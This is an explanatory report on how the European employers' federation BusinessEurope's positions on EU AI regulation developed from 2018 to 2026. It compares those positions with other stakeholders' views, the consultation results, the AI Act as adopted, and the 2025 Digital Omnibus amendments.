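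Separate schemes would let suppliers of hospital software use criteria that would not suit toys. They would also be cheaper for small firms, which are unlikely to put a scheduling program through requirements written for detecting tumours. However, companies that help write the criteria for their own label have a reason to make them easy to meet, and customers would struggle to compare several labels. BusinessEurope did not say in its key messages whether authorities should enforce the criteria.

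BusinessEurope had become a little less confident in the existing liability rules. In 2018 and 2019 it had called them fit for purpose, but now it wanted the EU to explore a "potential legal gap" concerning companies in high-risk AI supply chains that are not legally "producers" under the Product Liability Directive.

Suppose a hospital buys a scanner from one company and later installs diagnostic software from another, and the software harms a patient. The scanner's maker is clearly a producer but did nothing wrong. The software supplier may be at fault, but it was unclear whether the directive applied to software sold separately. If it did not, the patient would have to rely on national law. Extending the directive to such software would help the patient and protect the scanner's maker from blame for someone else's mistake, at the expense of the software supplier and its insurer.

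BusinessEurope asked only for the gap to be explored, and its key messages do not address the Commission's question about easing the burden of proof for victims. It later moved back towards its earlier view. In *Adapting liability rules to the digital age and artificial intelligence* (2022), it called the directive "future-proof" and wanted physical products to remain its basis, which would probably have left separate software suppliers outside its scope.

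### An agreement with the unions

In 2018 and 2019 BusinessEurope had said very little about AI that monitors workers or helps decide whom to hire and dismiss. It addressed both uses in June 2020, about three weeks before the position paper, by signing a framework agreement on digitalisation with the union confederation ETUC, the small-business association SMEunited and the public employers' body CEEP. The signatories left their national member organisations to carry out the agreement within three years, and did not ask the Council to turn it into EU law.

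The European Social Partners (2020) agreed that humans should remain in control of AI at work. They borrowed much of their language from the expert group's ethics guidelines, including the description of trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. They also agreed that before using an AI system, employers should assess its risks, including psychological harm and mental fatigue as well as physical injury. In their view, systems should be free from unfair bias, and how much explanation they need depends on how serious the consequences are.

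More specific measures apply to AI in recruitment, evaluation, promotion and dismissal. Employers should tell people about the system, and an affected worker can request human intervention, contest the decision and have the AI's results tested. It is unclear whether a rejected job applicant counts as a "worker". Employers should also collect data only for a concrete purpose. These measures partly meet industriAll Europe's 2019 demands, but they do not include a ban on unexplainable systems.

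The agreement is weaker than this list suggests. The signatories wrote that human control "should be guaranteed" and that the components of trustworthy AI "must be respected", but introduced the more specific points, such as risk assessments and the chance to contest a decision, only as "measures to be considered". They also set out a process in which employers and workers' representatives examine a new technology together, agree on a strategy and review the results, but gave the representatives no veto. If a country's organisations report no progress after four years, the European signatories can take "joint actions" with them to find a way forward, a much weaker measure than a fine. Workers with strong unions are likely to benefit most, and those without representatives may get little.

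Managers and workers know their own workplace better than legislators do, and they can change their arrangements when the technology changes. Senatori (2020), in the *Italian Labour Law e-Journal*, considered this procedural approach one of the agreement's most promising innovations.

In BusinessEurope's *EU social partners reach agreement on digitalisation*, Beyrer said that the Commission should "respect the autonomy of the EU social partners". He may have been hinting that the Commission should not legislate on the same subjects, although he did not mention the White Paper. ETUC did not regard the agreement as a substitute for legislation. Its *Resolution on the European strategies on artificial intelligence and data* (2020), which its executive committee adopted on 2 July, called for a legal framework that would in principle classify AI affecting workers' rights and working conditions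 as high-risk.

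## How did its position compare with others', and what did the law adopt?

BusinessEurope's July 2020 position was fairly typical of business groups, which mostly accepted binding rules for high-risk AI and tried to keep those rules narrow. The Commission's April 2021 proposal also applied most of its requirements to high-risk AI, but it defined the term more broadly than BusinessEurope wanted.

### The consultation results

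The European Commission published the results of its consultation on 17 July 2020, two days after the date on BusinessEurope's paper. It had received 1,215 replies:

| Respondents | Replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 406 | 33% |
| Companies and business associations | 352 | 29% |
| Civil society, including trade unions | 160 | 13% |
| Academic and research institutions | 152 | 13% |
| Public authorities | 73 | 6% |
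| Others | 72 | 6% |

Among respondents, 42% supported new legislation, 33% thought existing laws might need changes to close gaps, and only 3% thought existing law was sufficient. The second view was closer to what BusinessEurope wanted to try first. On scope, 43% agreed that new compulsory requirements should apply only to high-risk AI, while 30% doubted it. A slim majority of the companies that replied saw a need for new legislation on high-risk applications, according to Science|Business' *Opinion almost equally divided on new rules for high-risk artificial intelligence*.

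These figures describe the people and organisations that chose to reply. Each reply counts once, so a start-up with three employees has the same weight as a confederation that represents millions of firms.

In *AI Regulation in the European Union*, the political scientists Jonas Tallberg, Magnus Lundgren and Johannes Geith used descriptive statistics and regressions to analyse 505 replies from businesses, NGOs, research institutes and other non-state organisations located in the EU. They measured how concerned each respondent was about AI and what regulation it preferred. They expected companies and business associations to put innovation ahead of protection, because both kinds of organisation ultimately serve profit, and expected this preference to be more marked in countries with a strong commercial AI sector, where firms have more to gain from lenient rules.

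As expected, business was less concerned about the downsides of AI than other groups and more in favour of lax regulation, especially in countries with strong AI sectors. But every type of organisation expressed some concern and supported mandatory requirements of some kind. BusinessEurope's acceptance of binding rules in 2020 was therefore in line with the views of business respondents in general.

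Business makes up about 40% of respondents in the study and 29% in the Commission's count, probably because the Commission included individual citizens. Without them, the Commission's figure would be about 44%. Differences in how the two classified respondents and which countries they included could explain the remaining gap.

The study reports averages, so it cannot show what a particular association wanted. Its finding about countries is hard to apply to BusinessEurope, because the association has its office in Belgium but speaks for federations in countries with both strong and weak AI sectors. The study also measured only what organisations said they wanted and did not examine whether the Commission listened.

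### Other business groups

DIGITALEUROPE and Ibec, BusinessEurope's Irish member, accepted the idea of special rules for high-risk AI. In *Implementing an open European digital future*, Ibec called limiting the rules to high-risk applications "useful" and the Commission's two-part test "helpful", though it wanted more nuance.

Parts of Ibec's reply match BusinessEurope's papers almost word for word. BusinessEurope had argued in 2019 that the "heterogenous nature of AI and its applications" made a one-size-fits-all framework problematic, and Ibec used the same phrase, including the unusual spelling. Ibec also called AI a "suite" of technologies and wrote about Europe's "digital frontrunners" sharing best practice, and both expressions also appear in BusinessEurope's July paper. The overlap fits BusinessEurope's practice of drafting papers with its federations' experts, though it doesn't show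 who wrote the shared wording first.

The three organisations differed on how to identify high-risk AI. BusinessEurope stressed how widespread the damage to society might be. DIGITALEUROPE wanted regulators to consider the particular use and both the likelihood and severity of harm. Under its test, a surgical robot could count as high-risk even though it operates on one patient at a time, if a serious accident was likely enough. DIGITALEUROPE also wanted to exclude "immaterial damages", such as emotional distress, because they are hard to assess objectively.

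DIGITALEUROPE and Ibec thought the assessment should take account of the cost of not using AI. Ibec's example was an imperfect system that performs a life-saving task more accurately than the existing method, in which case refusing to use it could be irresponsible. This is a good reason to compare AI with the realistic alternative rather than with perfection, but a weaker one for exempting the system from checks, since someone has to test it to find out that it is more accurate.

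BusinessEurope's key messages did not mention conformity assessment, but Ibec and DIGITALEUROPE made specific proposals. Ibec thought most makers could certify their own systems before sale, with authorities checking products afterwards and outside bodies examining only some higher-risk ones. DIGITALEUROPE wanted assessment only where there was a serious risk of significant harm to health and safety, and wanted companies to do it themselves. It suggested certifying a company's development process instead of each product, so that software updates would not each need a new assessment. The disadvantage is that certifying the process does not guarantee the quality of each system.

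DIGITALEUROPE also shared BusinessEurope's worry about overlap. It wanted any AI requirements built into existing sector procedures, not a separate AI process, and it wanted sector regulators to keep enforcing them. BusinessEurope went a little further and asked that only one law apply to each product.

BusinessEurope was more open than DIGITALEUROPE and Ibec on labels and liability. DIGITALEUROPE called a voluntary label premature, and Ibec feared it would burden small firms and favour large ones. BusinessEurope suspected a gap in the Product Liability Directive, but DIGITALEUROPE saw "little to no gaps", and Ibec warned that extending the directive to software could make developers liable for problems they could not control.

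### Critics of the high-risk test

Critics outside industry thought the Commission's test would miss dangerous systems. AlgorithmWatch (2020), a Berlin-based non-profit that studies automated decisions, gave the examples of VioGén, a Spanish system that forecasts gender-based violence, and Ghostwriter, an application that detects exam fraud. It expected both to escape regulation because neither belonged to a high-risk sector. Whether they would escape depended on the final list of sectors, since the Commission had included "parts of the public sector" without deciding which.

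AlgorithmWatch suggested judging a system by its effect on people's life chances, the number of people affected, and whether it relies on mere correlations. BusinessEurope also cared about the number of people affected, but for AlgorithmWatch this was one of three criteria. A wrong VioGén forecast might leave a woman without police protection, which is serious for her even if such errors are rare.

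Critics and industry agreed that the Commission's wording was circular, because it defined high-risk AI partly as AI whose use was likely to create significant risks. AlgorithmWatch's Kayser-Bril called this "slightly tautological" in *EU Commission publishes white paper on AI regulation 20 days before schedule*, and DIGITALEUROPE made the same point in a footnote. But AlgorithmWatch wanted criteria that would cover more systems, as well as public registers of the systems that authorities use, while DIGITALEUROPE wanted the rules to target specific uses narrowly.

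The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other organisations, wanted to drop the sector condition. It gave the example of targeted advertising, a low-risk sector in which AI can still discriminate or divide voters. It asked for a list of characteristics that would make a use high-risk in any sector. It also wanted the rules for recruitment to cover dismissal and the evaluation of workers, and doubted that a single check before sale, or even repeated checks, would be enough.

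The EESC adopted this opinion in the same week as BusinessEurope's paper, by 207 votes to none with six abstentions. Its employer members may not have agreed with every paragraph, but none voted against the opinion, which proposed a much broader test than BusinessEurope's.

The consumer organisation BEUC (2020) objected to confining the rules to high-risk AI. It wanted basic duties, such as transparency, for every AI system and stricter ones as the possible harm increased. This approach is still risk-based and avoids a sudden jump from no new duties to all of them, but it would have brought many harmless products under the law. BEUC also wanted independent checks for high-risk systems and thought companies should in principle not assess these themselves.

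### Why the Commission chose a horizontal law

Before making its proposal, the Commission compared five options:

1. a voluntary labelling scheme
2. separate rules for particular sectors or uses
3. a horizontal law with mandatory requirements for high-risk AI
4. the same law, plus voluntary codes of conduct for other AI
5. a horizontal law with mandatory requirements for all AI

It chose the fourth because it thought that a voluntary scheme would do too little to protect people, that separate rules could leave gaps and contradict each other, and that requirements for all AI would impose costs on products that posed little danger. It estimated that a supplier would spend about €6,000–7,000 to make an average high-risk system worth €170,000 comply, and another €3,000–7,500 on verification.

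The Commission had therefore considered an option close to BusinessEurope's preference for amending existing laws and rejected it as the main solution. It also planned to revise sectoral safety laws and liability rules, but alongside the AI law rather than before it.

The proposal, which the Council of the European Union (2021) reprinted for its members' comments, combined requirements for high-risk AI with bans on certain practices and transparency rules. It answered BusinessEurope's July 2020 requests as follows:

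| BusinessEurope's request | Commission's proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust existing laws before making new ones | A new law, with changes to existing laws alongside it | Rejected |
| Set market access requirements only for high-risk AI | Such requirements for high-risk AI only, plus separate bans and transparency duties | Adopted |
| Define high risk by the "highest and most widespread societal damage" | A list of uses, plus AI in products that need an outside check; the number of people affected is only one factor in extending the list | Rejected |
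| Apply only one set of safety rules to each product | Both laws for products under the New Legislative Framework, but with one conformity assessment | Mostly rejected |
| Give each company in the supply chain clear responsibilities | Separate duties for providers, importers, distributors and users | Partly adopted |
| Let participants define voluntary labels from the bottom up | No label, but voluntary codes of conduct that companies and associations can write | Partly adopted |
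| Explore a gap in product liability law | Left to a separate reform | Not covered |

On the fourth row, the Commission accepted an "either/or" rule, but not for the products BusinessEurope had in mind. The text reprinted by the Council of the European Union lists products such as farm vehicles, motorcycles and ships' equipment, to which only Article 84 of the AI law would apply. That article covered the Commission's own reviews of the law, so it would place no direct duties on the makers. The same applied to cars. According to Just Auto's *CLEPA welcomes EC AI initiative*, the car suppliers' association supported this approach and wanted AI requirements added to the existing type-approval system. Machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices, which do come under the New Legislative Framework, would be subject to both the AI law and their existing product rules.

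The proposal used a fairly mechanical test for products. As industry groups described it in *Industry calls on the EU legislators to respect NLF principles*, AI would be high-risk if it met two conditions. It had to be a product covered by one of the listed safety laws, or a safety component of one, and that law had to require an outside body to assess the product. A surgical robot or a program that looks for tumours in scans would meet this test, however few patients it was used on. Recruitment software was on the separate list of high-risk uses, but its maker could carry out the assessment itself. Appointment-scheduling software was not on that list, even if it double-booked poorer patients.

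The critics got much of what they wanted. The Commission dropped the general sector test, and its list of high-risk systems included police systems that assess the risk to potential victims of crime, which seems to describe VioGén. The list also included AI for promoting, dismissing and monitoring workers, as the EESC had wanted. Makers of the listed systems would have to enter them in a public EU database. The final AI Act of 2024 added systems that detect cheating in exams and systems meant to influence how people vote.

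### Did BusinessEurope influence the proposal?

The agreement shown in the table does not establish that BusinessEurope had influence. The request that the Commission most clearly adopted, limiting market access requirements to high-risk AI, was already in the White Paper five months before BusinessEurope's position paper. DIGITALEUROPE, Ibec and many other respondents also supported it. The Commission would probably have proposed much the same thing without BusinessEurope.

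Better evidence of influence would be a draft that changed soon after BusinessEurope sent comments or met officials, especially if the new wording was close to its own and no other group had asked for it. Internal notes or interviews in which officials explained the change would also help. The "either/or" rule would have been a good test because it was fairly distinctive, but the Commission did not adopt it for the products in question. This doesn't prove that BusinessEurope had no influence, since lobbying can also keep a stricter idea out of the published text, though showing that would require earlier drafts.

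### What BusinessEurope kept and dropped

By October 2021 BusinessEurope was trying to improve the proposal and no longer asked for existing laws to come first. It agreed that some of the listed uses needed specific requirements. It kept part of its old argument in a new form, wanting the law to regulate high-risk AI only where there was "a clear regulatory gap".

It also softened its demand about overlap, asking only that the high-risk rules be consistent with sectoral legislation. Its key messages no longer mentioned voluntary labels, the liability gap or "widespread societal damage", and referred instead to the actual risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, which better fits harm to individuals.

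Some of BusinessEurope's requests were new. It thought the proposed definition of AI was too broad and preferred the expert group's. BEUC had recommended the same definition a year earlier for a different reason. It feared that companies would exploit vague wording to argue that their products were not AI. BusinessEurope also welcomed the option for companies to check their own compliance, and wanted regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision, to be mandatory rather than voluntary.

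The Council moved towards BusinessEurope's position on two of these points, the definition of AI and the classification of high-risk systems. BusinessEurope (2022) praised these changes but was still "gravely troubled" by the overall direction. The final AI Act exempts systems on the list of high-risk uses if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task. This gave BusinessEurope some of the differentiation it had asked for.

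In November 2023, with negotiations almost over, BusinessEurope's *The AI Act's Final Stretch* (2023) said that "bolting" AI to the New Legislative Framework had caused several problems. In 2020, BusinessEurope had defended the framework as containing sector laws that would apply instead of an AI law, but the Commission had used it as the model for the AI law. This approach was also difficult for firms that had never made physical products. DIGITALEUROPE (2021) had warned that it would be challenging for most companies, particularly smaller software providers.

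### The overlap complaint since 2025

In July 2025, a year after the EU adopted the AI Act, BusinessEurope published *Simplifying the EU Digital Rulebook* (2025), which lists 29 problems with EU digital laws and suggests a remedy for each. The paper does not repeat BusinessEurope's earlier demand that only one law apply to each product, and mostly asks for smaller changes.

One dispute concerned radio equipment, which includes many wireless devices. Under the AI Act, AI in a product is high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment. BusinessEurope argued that a manufacturer who follows recognised European standards does not need one, so the AI should not count as high-risk. The Commission thought it was high-risk whether or not such standards existed. BusinessEurope's reading fits the words of the law quite well, but it could put two equally dangerous devices in different classes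 because their manufacturers had chosen different ways to comply. The Commission's reading avoids this but means more paperwork for manufacturers who follow the standards.

Other complaints were about laws that define the same term differently or demand similar documents. The AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Machinery Regulation each define "substantial modification" differently, so an update to a machine's software may count as one under one law but not another. Platforms that use algorithms to assign work come under the AI Act, the GDPR and the Platform Work Directive. BusinessEurope proposed a single risk assessment that would satisfy all three. It also wanted to end platforms' duty to give workers and their representatives the data protection assessments of these systems. The single assessment would save work without necessarily weakening anyone's protection, but ending the duty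 would make it harder for workers to challenge the software.

BusinessEurope's most urgent request was to delay the high-risk duties by at least 24 months, both for AI in regulated products and for the separate list of high-risk uses. The Commission had scheduled its guidelines on high-risk AI for February 2026, and the first duties were to apply that August. Energy companies had even less time, because governments had until July 2026 to identify critical entities.

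The Commission agreed to part of this in its Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments it proposed on 19 November 2025. The high-risk rules would apply only once standards and other support were ready, with a delay of up to 16 months (European Commission, *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow*, 2025). For AI in regulated products, the maximum delay was 12 months. The Commission also proposed dropping the compulsory template for monitoring high-risk AI after sale, which BusinessEurope had also requested in July.

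Under the omnibus proposal, makers of machinery, toys and lifts would still have to follow both the AI Act and their sector's law. But in December 2025, as part of a reform of medical-device law, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to the category in which the AI Act imposes no direct duties. The tumour-detection program would then come under medical-device law alone, much as BusinessEurope's 2020 rule would have required.

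The Parliament and the Council had to approve these changes, and the delay had to become law before 2 August 2026 to take effect in time. The German industry federation BDI still described the AI omnibus as a proposal on 10 March 2026, in *Digital Fitness Check* (2026).
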